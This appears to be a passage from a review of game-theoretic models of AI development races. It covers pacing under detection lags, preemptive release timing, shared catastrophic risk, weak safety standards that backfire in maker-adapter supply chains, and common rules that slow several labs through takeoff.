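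A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh find that joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every positive lag.

Impatience has the same effect in the repeated race between two developers. Complete safety could last there if the discount factor δ was at least 0.2 and each developer detected a lapse after one generation. If a lapse is detected only after k generations, the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.2. Complete safety could then last with a lag of up to 15 generations if δ = 0.9, but only two if δ = 0.5.

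### Knowing a rival's capability and knowing its conduct

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that learning about rivals' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster when small leads usually decide the race, which seems to weaken the case for transparency. Their result differs from those that favor transparency mainly because the rivals learn different things.

In the model, each state starts with a fixed capability and chooses its safety level only once. Even when capabilities are public, neither state can observe whether its rival is being careful and respond. Information can change how much a state thinks it would gain by being less careful, but it cannot help the two states enforce an agreement.

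In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning a rival's capability can greatly raise or lower the safety level a team chooses. Suppose a team with a capability of 0.5 faces one rival and has full enmity. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.25. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.4, it cuts its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead. If it learns that its rival's capability is zero, it raises its safety level to 0.5.

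In the pacing model with hidden progress, by contrast, each firm knows that they started level but not how fast its rival has moved since. It learns this when the rival releases a new AI model, so information about capability is also evidence of conduct, and each firm can respond to it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer historical cases for and against rivals knowing each other's capabilities. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with rivals, who did not know how far it had got. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states openly accept that they are far behind the nuclear powers and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. But the treaty is not a clean test of the value of knowing capabilities, because it also relies on inspections, which show how states behave.

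Wrong beliefs about a rival can also drive a race, even when the rival is barely competing. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Better information about Germany's capability might have slowed that race without any agreement.

### Disclosing internal models

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. They suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could track this progress. If an evaluator promptly told rivals that a company had sped up, the lag before they noticed would end with the evaluator's report instead of a product release.

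Both companies would need to accept such monitoring. A company that discloses its progress makes its own cheating harder, which should reassure its rival, but the company learns nothing about what the rival is doing. If the rival's lag remains longer than L*, it still has a reason to race in secret.

The two lines of research also suggest limiting what evaluators disclose. A statement that a company has stayed within an agreed pace gives rivals what they need to keep pacing, but a detailed ranking of internal models might show them that the race is very close. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more when developers understand well how extra resources turn into progress, as they might when improving an existing technology. Detailed disclosure is therefore riskier if AI companies can predict what another large training run will achieve. But the two kinds of information are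 hard to separate completely, because evaluators have to measure capability to judge how fast it is growing.

Disclosure should probably cover companies that are behind as well as the leaders. In an extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the chance of disaster too. When neither state knows any capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both states' safety counts equally, each chooses 55% of the safety level it would choose if only the winner's safety mattered, unless it would have chosen complete safety anyway. This is because each state bears all of the competitive disadvantage of its own caution, while its rival gets part of the benefit.

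The hidden-progress model also assumes that a system is harmless until the company releases it. If a system could cause a disaster before release, racing in secret would be less attractive to the company, because the danger would begin before the profits. But people outside the company would be exposed to a risk they could not see.

When a company holds back a finished model for safety tests, rivals wait longer to see it. If the company says nothing, they cannot tell whether it is testing carefully or building a lead, and the delay may make pacing harder to sustain. The company can take its time over testing and still keep rivals informed by letting an evaluator confirm what the model can do and how quickly its successor is advancing.

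## Releasing now or waiting until the system is safer

A developer can often make a system safer by testing it for longer before release. A developer with no rivals only has to weigh the added safety against what it loses by waiting, as in the earlier launch example. A developer with rivals also has to consider that one of them may release first. *Preemption* means moving earlier than one would alone, to get ahead of a rival.

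### How rivals compete away the gain from waiting

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, gives an example in which a system's quality after t units of development is 1 − exp(−t), so it improves quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Whichever of two firms releases first permanently takes 70% of the market. With a discount rate of 0.1 per unit of time, a firm with no rival would release at t = 2.40, when quality has reached 91% of its maximum and its growth rate has fallen to the discount rate.

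If both firms waited until t = 2.40 and split the market, each would earn 0.36. But a firm that released just before then would take 70% of the market and earn 0.50, so its rival would plan to release even earlier. This undercutting stops only at t = 0.38, when quality is 32% and releasing first earns no more than waiting until t = 2.40 for the remaining 30%. Each firm then earns 0.21, whether it releases first or second, so both would gain from a binding promise to wait.

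Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, proved that with two firms, the threat of preemption makes leading and following equally profitable. They also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can instead wait for the late date that suits them best. Qi's example rules this out because even a momentary lead secures the larger share forever. A short lead would be worth much less in a market where customers switched easily.

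Firms may also not try to preempt each other when they lose little by waiting. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms adding capacity in a growing market with no risk of disaster. If the market's average growth rate is close to the risk-free interest rate, or demand is very volatile, the only equilibrium is for both to invest at the socially best date.

In Qi's example, patience delays release much more for a firm on its own than for firms in a race. Cutting the discount rate from 0.2 to 0.05 moves the lone firm's release from 1.79 to 3.04, but the first release in a race only from 0.31 to 0.44. Competition affects the first release in a race more than patience does. If a third firm enters and the two that don't lead share the remaining 30%, the first release comes at 0.17 instead of 0.38.

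In Qi's example, one firm should release early and the other late, because a firm that released at 0.38 alongside its rival would earn only 0.15, less than the 0.21 from following at 2.40. Qi instead concludes that both firms release together at 0.38, and cites November 2025, when four developers released frontier models within two weeks. Since the example predicts staggered releases, that cluster is not evidence for it.

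### When a shared disaster does not slow the race

The firms in Qi's model ignore the harm that an early release does. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that a disaster would hurt both developers and finds that they may still rush to release.

Either developer can release AGI at any time, at a cost of I. A system that works as intended is worth V, which fluctuates over time. The chance that it works, π, rises towards 1 as safety research continues, with diminishing returns. If it fails, each developer loses D. The developer that releases second gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

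- (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I for the first to release;
- SπV − (1 − π)D for the other.

A developer would rather release than let its rival do so once the first payoff exceeds the second. The expected disaster loss, (1 − π)D, appears in both and cancels, which leaves the *preemption threshold*:

V_P = I/((1 − 2S)π).

The release is worth its risk to the developer only if the first payoff is above zero. This gives what Tan calls the *survival threshold*:

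V_S = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

A planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until V reached (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. The table uses I = 1 and S = 0.

| Case | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| π = 0.8, D = 20 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| Disaster twice as bad (D = 40) | 1.25 | 11.25 | 21.25 |
| Safer system (π = 0.95, D = 20) | 1.05 | 2.11 | 3.16 |

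Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose V is 4 in the first case. A developer that releases expects to lose 1.8, but if its rival releases instead, it expects to lose 4. It therefore releases, although both would be better off if nobody did. Like the firms that split resources between speed and safety, these developers race even though their expected value is negative. A worse disaster widens the region but does not delay the release.

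Tan compares releasing now with the rival releasing now instead. The danger is the same in both cases, so the disaster loss cancels. This comparison is fair if the rival is about to release, or if V is certain to reach the survival threshold eventually. In the second case, each developer would want to release just before the other, which would push the release point down to V_P.

D matters again if something delays or prevents the rival's release. Suppose the rival would release only after π had risen from 0.8 to 0.9. With D = 20, the developer's expected loss from letting the rival go first would then be 2 instead of 4, ignoring discounting, and the developer would release now only if V were above 3.75. With D = 40, it would release now only if V were above 6.25. If the rival were never going to release, the developer would wait at least until V reached the survival threshold.

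Tan accepts part of this point. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival is far from being able to release, the leading developer can go back to asking whether release is worth the risk. But monitoring could also show a trailing developer that its rival is almost ready, and the trailing developer might then rush out an unsafe system.

### Discounting and beliefs in Tan's model

The discount rate doesn't affect either threshold, because Tan treats every gain and loss in the formulas as arriving at release. It would matter if they arrived at different times. Suppose the prize came at release but any disaster struck ten years later. In the first case in the table, the preemption threshold would stay at 1.25 at any discount rate, while the survival threshold would be 3.09 at a rate of 10% a year and 4.95 at 3%. A more patient developer would therefore release at the same point, even though it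 would give the later disaster more weight.

If the prize also arrived ten years later and only the cost I were immediate, a lower discount rate would lead to an earlier release. Cutting the rate from 10% to 3% would lower the preemption threshold from 3.40 to 1.69, and the survival threshold by the same amount.

The survival threshold is also only a break-even point. A developer without rivals might wait well beyond it, until a date that depends on its discount rate, but Tan leaves calculating that date to future work.

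Tan also considers developers that believe they are safer than their rivals. With S = 0, the preemption threshold becomes

(I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self.

A developer that puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 78% would release at a V of 0.75 instead of 1.25. Doubling D to 40 would lower that to 0.25, so in this case a greater fear of disaster speeds up the release. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. Under the same formula, a developer that thought its rival was safer would wait longer.

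Some people hope that a limited accident would act as a warning and slow the race, but Tan thinks this unlikely because a higher estimate of D does not change the preemption threshold. However, an accident could make developers less confident that their systems work. If their estimate of π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2, so a warning could have some effect even in Tan's model.

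### States that can build now or wait

Tan's developers are equally advanced, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* one state can know more about the technology than the other. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which both can see. In every period, it has some chance of moving up a level and decides whether to wait or build. If it builds, it can choose the most capable version its knowledge allows or a weaker one that it understands better. The weaker version is less likely to win the race but also less likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 can win without any risk.

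The winner gets 0 and the loser −e, where e is enmity as before, and each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. The states do not discount the future. The effect of adding discounting is unclear because it would depend on how outcomes are scored. Here every outcome is zero or a loss, so an impatient state would want to delay the end of the race. It would want to hurry if the same outcomes were scored as gains.

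A simplified version shows when the state that is behind becomes dangerous. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it builds now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise it still loses. Building is the better choice if

e(w + d) > d.

If the laggard's technology has a 19% chance of winning (w) and an 11% chance of causing a disaster (d), the laggard gambles when enmity is above 0.37. If the chance of winning is only 4%, enmity must be above 0.73. The main danger is therefore a hostile laggard whose technology has a fair chance of working. If that laggard caught up, it could build an equally powerful system that it understood better, perhaps with a 1% risk of disaster, so in such cases a close race is safer than one with a gap.

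The same pattern appears in the full model when the weaker version carries little risk, the stronger one carries a moderate risk, and knowledge advances very slowly or very fast. When enmity is lower or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits. If it catches up in these cases, the race becomes more dangerous because both states start to build. At very low enmity, both wait for the risk-free technology. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, closer races are always more dangerous because a laggard can't win by luck with inferior technology.

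A severe trade-off between safety and performance can unexpectedly lead states to wait and build cautiously. In one example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. Building at the limit of a state's knowledge carries a 22% risk of disaster, while building more cautiously carries a 5% risk. Neither state builds until the laggard catches up, and both are cautious even then. In the model's safest equilibrium, the overall chance of disaster is about 4%.

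Suppose safety research cuts the 22% risk to 16%. Both states then build the most powerful version they can straight away, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Even if research cut the risk to 6%, the overall chance would be about 6%, still higher than without the research. This is *risk compensation*, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. It matters less when enmity is high, because hostile states are more likely to be building already, and safety research then makes what they build less dangerous.

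*Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that researchers should sometimes withhold small safety improvements until they add up to a large one. That advice is hard to follow because it helps only if fear of a disaster is what restrains the states, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether it is.

### Remedies aimed at the release date

Tan proposes changing the payoffs, either by sharing the prize or by requiring the developer that releases first to put up money that it could lose. In the first case in the table, giving the second developer 44% of the prize raises the preemption threshold to 11.25, the planner's level. At 50%, neither developer wants to go first, because only the first pays the cost I.

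Tan derives a deposit of 2D, or 40 in the example, and admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. But in the formula, Tan assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if its system fails, while in the text, Tan says the developer loses it whenever it releases without a safety certificate. Under the rule in the text, a deposit of 2(1 − π)D, or 8 in the example, has the same effect.

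*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026), a theoretical preprint, builds on Tan's model and proposes a remedy that needs no coercion. An independent body would match AI companies that could gain by sharing data or computing power, charge them a fee equal to the expected harm from their faster progress, and spend the money on safety research. As π rose, the survival threshold would fall towards the preemption threshold until the region between them closed.

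The region closes when (1 − π)D is at most IS/(1 − 2S). With I = 1, D = 20 and a second-place share of 10%, π must be at least 99.4%. If second place gets no share, the region never closes while any risk remains. The mechanism therefore closes the region only when hardly any danger is left, and a developer might well have released the system before then. Kapelko also shows that the scheme can backfire if the research it pays for speeds up capabilities.

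The fee is a further difficulty because it rises with D. If safety learning and the value of AGI progress at the same rate, Kapelko's formulas imply that companies gain from joining only when V is greater than (1 − π)D. At π = 0.8, V must be above 4, whereas preemption begins at 1.56. Between those values, companies would not gain from joining, contrary to Kapelko's expectation that they will join willingly because cooperation would be worth far more to them than the fee.

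Qi compares taxes, quality standards and compulsory waiting periods. In Qi's example, a tax equal to the harm from releasing an unfinished system moves the first release from 0.38 to 0.78, while the socially best date is 2.64. Qi argues that the tax can't remove the incentive to release before rivals, and that the best outcome requires both the tax and a minimum standard.

The first part is correct for a tax equal to the harm. A much larger tax could delay the first release to 2.64, but in the example it would have to be more than a hundred times the harm, and the second firm would then wait too long. The second part conflicts with another of Qi's results, that the right standard is enough by itself. If firms may not release until quality reaches 93%, they must wait until 2.64. By then both have passed the date they would choose alone, so they release at once and the tax adds nothing.

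Qi also claims that a compulsory waiting period makes systems worse, but this does not follow from Qi's own payoffs. Qi argues that if firms have to stop development when they submit a system for review, they will submit it earlier by the length of the wait. But the wait reduces the value of going first and of going second by the same proportion, so firms still submit at 0.38 and release the same system later. If firms can keep improving the system during the review, they do submit earlier, but they still release it at 0.38 with the same quality as before, unless the wait is longer than 0.38. Qi gets a worse system only by combining the two cases, so that firms submit early and also cannot improve the system during the review.

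Another option is to stagger access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory whose new system could help both attackers and defenders. The system speeds up defenders less, because they have to build and test a fix while attackers only have to exploit the flaw. Giving defenders the system first gives them time to fix flaws before attackers can use it, and the laboratory chooses this in 80–95% of the simulated cases. These percentages are not measurements, because the simulations rely on estimates from language models. The model also includes only one laboratory, so it leaves out the possibility that a rival releases to everyone first.

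## How a weak safety standard can lower safety

The quality standard in Qi's example works because it is much stricter than what the firms would choose. A *safety standard* is a legal minimum on a developer's safety level. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, show that a standard set below what firms already do can lower safety if it applies to only one of two firms that build a product together.

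These two firms are partners in a supply chain. The maker develops a general-purpose AI model, and the adapter turns it into a product for a particular field, such as a tool that writes up doctors' notes. They share the revenue and do not compete with each other, so the result does not directly describe a race between AI companies.

### The order of play

In an earlier version of the paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) set out four steps:

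1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the maker, the adapter or both.
2. The two firms bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The maker brings the technology to a safety level β_0, or withdraws.
4. The adapter raises safety to its final level, β_1, or withdraws.

If either firm withdraws, both get nothing. The published version drops the second step from the main model, holds the split fixed and treats bargaining as a variation.

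In the simplest case, safety is the only thing the firms invest in. The maker's payoff is

U_G = bRβ_1 − c_0β_0²,

and the adapter's is

U_D = (1 − b)Rβ_1 − c_1(β_1 − β_0)².

R is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and b is the maker's share of that revenue. The costs c_0 and c_1 multiply the square of each firm's contribution, so each further unit of safety costs more than the last. Laufer and colleagues write δ for b and r for R, but neither symbol refers to discounting. All payoffs arrive at the same time, so the firms' patience doesn't matter. The model includes no separate loss from a disaster, so the firms care about safety only because customers pay more for a safer product.

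### Why the maker stops investing

The adapter moves last. Without a standard, it adds (1 − b)R/(2c_1) to whatever safety level it receives. The maker knows that each unit it contributes will raise final safety by one unit, so it chooses β_0 = bR/(2c_0).

Suppose b = 0.5, R = 2 and both costs are 1. Each firm then contributes 0.5 and final safety is 1. Each firm receives revenue of 1 and spends 0.25, which leaves a payoff of 0.75.

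Now suppose that the law requires the adapter's product to reach 0.8, which is below the 1 that the market already delivers. If the maker contributes nothing, the adapter can no longer stop at 0.5 and must raise safety to 0.8 by itself. The maker then receives revenue of 0.8 at no cost, which is better than 0.75, so it contributes nothing. The adapter's payoff drops from 0.75 to 0.16, but it carries on because withdrawing would pay nothing. Final safety falls from 1 to 0.8.

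Without the law, a maker that contributed nothing would have earned only 0.5, because the adapter would have stopped at a safety level of 0.5. The standard guarantees a safer product than that, even if the maker contributes nothing.

| Standard on the adapter alone | Maker's contribution | Final safety | Maker's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
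| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 1.5 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 2 | 1.66 | 0 |

For any standard between 0.5 and 1, a maker that contributes nothing earns an amount equal to the standard, so it stops investing once the standard passes 0.75. Final safety is then lower than without regulation until the standard reaches 1, which Laufer and colleagues call *backfiring*. A standard below 0.75 has no effect. A standard between 1 and 4 raises safety, and the maker has to contribute just enough to keep the adapter from withdrawing. Above 4, the two firms cannot both cover their costs, so there is no product.

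In general, the range of standards that backfire has width bR/(4c_0) and ends at the safety level the market would deliver, provided the adapter would still take part if the maker contributed nothing. The 2025 version proves that in this one-attribute game, some standard backfires for every split that gives both firms a share. A standard just below the market's level costs the maker almost no revenue but lets it cut its safety spending substantially.

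### What bargaining over the split changes

The range of standards that backfire widens as the maker's share of the revenue grows. With the same costs and R as before, standards from 0.9 to 1 backfire if the maker gets 20% of the revenue, and standards from about 0.61 to 1 backfire if it gets 80%.

If the firms can renegotiate once they know the standard, they can avoid some of the damage. With a standard of 0.8 and an equal split, their combined payoff is 0.96. If they cut the maker's share to just under 40%, the maker does slightly better by investing than by contributing nothing. Final safety then stays at 1, and the combined payoff is about 1.48.

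This remedy becomes more expensive as the standard approaches 1, because the maker's share has to shrink. The maker then invests less, and the adapter has to make nearly all the investment at a steeply rising cost. By the formulas above, firms that choose the split with the highest combined payoff will accept lower safety once the standard passes about 0.88. If they maximise the product of their payoffs, a common bargaining rule proposed by John Nash, the threshold is about 0.93. In this example, bargaining therefore removes at least half of the range of standards that lower safety, and cuts the largest possible fall in safety from 25% to 12% or less.

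The worked example in the 2025 version falls within the remaining range. Its standard is 0.98 when converted to R = 2. The firms give the maker about 88% of the revenue and share the safety work equally, and final safety falls by 2%. In the published simulations, Laufer and colleagues find that a standard can lower safety under each of the three bargaining rules they try, but only a narrow set of standards does so, and the effects are modest.

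These calculations assume that the firms bargain after the regulator announces the standard. A standard introduced partway through a long contract, when the split is already fixed, could do more harm.

### Standards on both firms

Each firm in the example invests too little even to maximize the firms' combined payoff, because it pays the full cost of its contribution but gets only half of the revenue. The combined payoff would be highest if each contributed 1, for a final safety level of 2. Each would then earn 1 instead of 0.75.

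The firms cannot reach this outcome just by promising it to each other. Once the maker has contributed 1, the adapter does best to add only 0.5, which gives the adapter a payoff of 1.25 and the maker 0.5. The maker expects this and goes back to contributing 0.5.

A law can make the promise binding. If it requires a safety level of 1 from the maker and 2 from the finished product, each firm contributes 1 and earns 1. Both firms gain and final safety doubles. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a *commitment device* that the firms would be willing to pay for. They prove that under any split that gives both firms a share, a small enough increase in both requirements above the unregulated levels benefits both firms, as long as the finished product's requirement rises twice as much as the maker's.

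The 2025 version suggests this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation. But a company might also want rules that burden its competitors more than itself, and the model can't account for that motive because it doesn't include competitors.

A strict standard on the adapter alone can make the product just as safe. In the table, a standard of 2 on the adapter produces a final safety level of 2 without any requirement on the maker. But this leaves the adapter with no profit, so any unexpected cost would drive it out of the market. The combined payoff is also lower, at 1.66 instead of 2, because the adapter does most of the safety work. In this example, adding the requirement on the maker changes how the work and profits are divided, but not how safe the product is.

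With weaker standards, a requirement on the maker does affect safety. A standard on the maker alone never lowers safety, because the adapter still adds its own 0.5. For example, if the maker has to contribute 0.8, final safety rises to 1.3.

A requirement on the maker also limits the harm from a weak standard on the adapter. If the maker must contribute at least g, a standard on the adapter lowers safety only if it is between 0.75 + g² and 1. At g = 0.2 the range is 0.79 to 1, and at g = 0.5 it disappears. A regulator could therefore prevent a standard on the adapter from lowering safety by requiring the maker to contribute only what it already does.

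### Adding performance, and customers who pay little for safety

In the full model, the firms also invest in performance, which customers pay for as well. Work on safety may make performance cheaper or more expensive to improve.

Laufer and colleagues solved a basic version of this game for 105,651 pairs of standards. In this version, the firms split revenue equally, safety and performance cost the same and bring in the same revenue, and neither affects the other's cost. They found one region of standards in which safety is lower than without regulation and another in which both firms are better off. In another 49,686 simulated games with different revenue splits, the combined payoff was highest when each firm's standard required twice the safety contribution that the firm would have made without regulation. These results were calculated from the model's equations using chosen values, without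 data on real firms.

Another of their illustrations has one maker and three adapters, in fields such as healthcare, law and finance. A single standard on the adapters lowers safety in all three fields. A standard on the maker alone raises safety slightly in all three, and standards on both keep that improvement and also raise safety in the least safe field.

When safety work makes performance more expensive, the firms may specialise. In the 2025 version's simulations, a standard on the adapter alone leads the maker to work only on performance and leave safety to the adapter. If the two goals conflict severely and the standard applies to the maker alone, the maker works on safety and the adapter on performance.

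How much customers pay for safety matters because a standard can lower safety only if there is some to begin with. A later version, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (June 2025), proves that some standard backfires whenever the interaction between the two costs is small enough for both firms to invest in safety and performance without regulation. If a unit of each costs the same, the condition is

k < r_β/r_α,

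as long as customers pay no more for safety than for performance. Here k measures how far safety and performance get in each other's way, relative to the cost of either. The right-hand side is what customers pay for a unit of safety divided by what they pay for a unit of performance. With k = 0.2, neither firm invests in safety if customers pay less than a fifth as much for it as for performance. A standard that leaves the firms in business can then only raise safety.

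If the two goals do not conflict, a standard can backfire however little customers pay, but when they pay little there is less safety to lose. In the safety-only example, cutting R from 2 to 0.2 reduces the market's safety level from 1 to 0.1. Only standards between 0.075 and 0.1 then backfire, and almost any standard worth passing would be stricter than 0.1.

The June 2025 version states its theorem for a standard just below the *maker's* unregulated contribution. This appears to be a mistake, because in the equal-split example that standard would be just under 0.5 and would change nothing. The proof's introduction refers to a standard close to the product's final safety level, and the result holds there.

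### When a regulator might set such a standard

Yildirim (2026) reported the result for the technology site Gizmodo under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*. That headline is stronger than the model supports. In the paper, a "weak" standard is one at or below the safety level that the market already delivers, and in the example most such standards have no effect. A standard above the market's level still raises safety, even if it is too low to satisfy the public.

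Laufer makes a more cautious claim in an article for Fast Company Middle East, writing that the product could end up "no safer overall" when rules apply only to the adapter. The published paper presents its claims as "model-based existence results, rather than direct policy prescriptions". It mentions Colorado's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 1047 and the EU AI Act as examples of laws and bills that distinguish between developers and the firms that use their models, but it does not estimate their effects.

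A regulator would have little reason to set a standard below the safety that every product already has, but a single standard covering several fields might fall below the safety of some products. Suppose a maker supplies one adapter in medicine and another in customer service, and takes half of the revenue from each. A unit of safety earns 2 in medicine and 0.5 in customer service, and all costs are 1 as before. Without regulation, the maker contributes 0.625, and final safety is 1.125 in medicine and 0.75 in customer service.

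A standard of 0.9 for both products raises safety in customer service to 0.9 but lowers it in medicine to 1. The customer-service adapter now has to reach 0.9 whatever the maker does, so the maker no longer gains anything there from extra safety work and cuts its contribution to 0.5. Average safety rises slightly, but people could be worse off if failures in medicine do more harm than failures in customer service. Separate standards for each field, or a requirement that the maker keep contributing 0.625, would avoid the loss.

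Competition between makers could also limit backfiring. In the original example with a standard of 0.8, the adapter earns only 0.16 when the maker contributes nothing. A rival maker could offer a model with a safety level of 0.5 in return for 60% of the revenue. The adapter would then earn 0.56. The rival would earn 0.83, which is more than the 0.80 that the first maker gets by contributing nothing. Final safety would be 0.9, so some of the loss in safety would remain. Competition would work this way only if adapters could judge how safe a model is before choosing it. Laufer and colleagues leave competition among makers and adapters to future work.

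The paper's model also assumes that an adapter that spends enough can replace any safety work the maker skips. A firm that builds a medical product can add filters and test for errors in its own field, but it may be unable to remove a dangerous capability from an AI model that someone else trained. If so, a maker that did less safety work could leave the product with risks that the adapter's standard does not measure, or make the standard impossible to meet. The paper's model also never lets the adapter lower safety, although the June 2025 version notes that improving an AI model's performance for a particular use sometimes weakens its safeguards.

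### What carries over to a race

Without regulation, the adapter adds 0.5 regardless of how much the maker contributes. Under a binding standard, the adapter must make up every unit the maker leaves out, so the two firms' contributions become perfect substitutes. In the earlier example of two developers that share the benefits of safety research, the follower made up only a third of what the leader left out.

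The same problem could therefore arise among rivals if a law required a minimum total of something they all share. For example, if two AI companies had to ensure a minimum amount of joint safety research, and the second had to cover any shortfall, the first would have reason to do less.

When rivals build separate systems, however, one company's compliance does not make another's system safer, and a company cannot count its rival's safety work toward its own standard. Whether a legal minimum on one rival would slow the others, as a credible commitment does in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, depends on how they respond to a slower competitor, not on the free-riding that causes the result for makers and adapters.

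## Rules that bind every developer

In the race between two developers, a legal minimum on safety raises both safety and expected payoffs. Without a law, each developer chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If a law requires at least 0.75, each developer would prefer to drop to 0.625 against a rival at 0.75, so both choose exactly 0.75. Each still wins half the time, but three-quarters of victories are safe instead of half, so each developer's expected payoff rises to 0.375.

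Neither developer would adopt this standard alone if it expected its rival to stay at 0.5, because its payoff at 0.75 would be only 0.1875. A company can therefore ask for a law in good faith and still decline to follow the same standard before the law passes.

A *common rule* is a limit on speed or a safety standard that binds every developer in the race. Any common standard between 0.5 and 1 gives each developer a payoff of half the standard, so both would vote for complete safety. A common standard below 0.5 changes nothing, whereas a weak standard on one partner in a supply chain can do harm. The developers agree because safety's only drawback for them is losing speed relative to each other, and a rule that slows both removes that drawback. In practice, delay also postpones profits, so a common rule has to bring enough benefit to justify the delay.

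### Racing through the takeoff period

Gan estimates how much a common rule would slow a race among three AI labs. The race covers a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and keeps the same split throughout. The model then works as follows:

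- Computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the amount that a lab spends on research only doubles its speed, but by the end of the period better AI makes research ten times as fast for the same computing power.
- Danger comes both from having a system of a given capability in use, which adds risk every month, and from training a stronger one, which adds risk with every step forward.
- Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A year of it at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

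A slower lab spends more months exposed to danger, but it reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety. In Gan's calibration, the added knowledge reduces risk more than the longer exposure increases it.

When the three labs race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of disaster. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in roughly the last three months. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, the share spent on capability research falls to 0.06%, the labs take 69 months to finish, and the chance of disaster is about 6%.

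Even with a research share of 0.06%, each lab would end up using more computing power for research than it had in total at the start, because its computing power would grow about 2,900-fold in 69 months. The result therefore depends on computing power doubling every six months for almost six years, even though AI would improve very slowly for most of that time. By Gan's formulas, the labs would reach the halfway point on the capability scale only after about 64 months.

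A shorter delay achieves much less. If the rule can add at most 12 months, the chance of disaster falls only to 47%.

### What makes a lab accept a month's delay

Suppose the cumulative hazard would fall by V if every lab delayed one more month. If only one of N equal labs waits, the hazard falls by V/N. That lab also loses a fraction r of its payoff to discounting and is less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership.

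The second loss depends on two quantities. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much a head start matters, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. When the labs are level, a month's delay costs one of them a fraction κπ(N − 1)/N of its payoff through worse odds. It therefore waits only if V/N is at least r + κπ(N − 1)/N. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κπ(N − 1).

Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals then has a 55% chance of winning the prize. The minimum reduction in hazard that would make a racing lab accept another month has three parts:

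| Reason for speed | Formula | Percentage points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κπ(N − 1) | 7.5 |
| Total | | 8.3 |

A common rule slows all the labs together, so no lab's odds of winning change, and it accounts for the whole hazard. Discounting is then the only remaining reason to stop waiting, and the labs should keep waiting as long as another month cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

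The contest accounts for about nine-tenths of the total, but its share of the difference in disaster risk depends on which cause of racing Gan removes first.

| What drives the labs, besides discounting | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
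| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if it is done after removing the hazard externality, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it adds needs only a third as much benefit from the contest to justify the same speed.

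### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan chose κ so that racing labs in the model spend 50% of their computing power on research, rather than measuring how strongly AI companies respond to the prize. The 7.5 points for the contest are therefore what remains after accounting for discounting and the hazard externality. The result is sensitive to the choice of κ. If κ were half as large, racing labs would spend 8% on research and the chance of disaster would be 49%.

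The 18 months, the 75% chance of disaster and the number of labs are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries a 25% chance of disaster at full speed. The common rule then lowers that chance to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second. Averaged over the two orders, the hazard externality matters slightly more than the contest.

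If the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ can make labs settle on a 50% research share, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push them past 50%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the probability in the model should be higher because the model assumes a takeoff at full speed.

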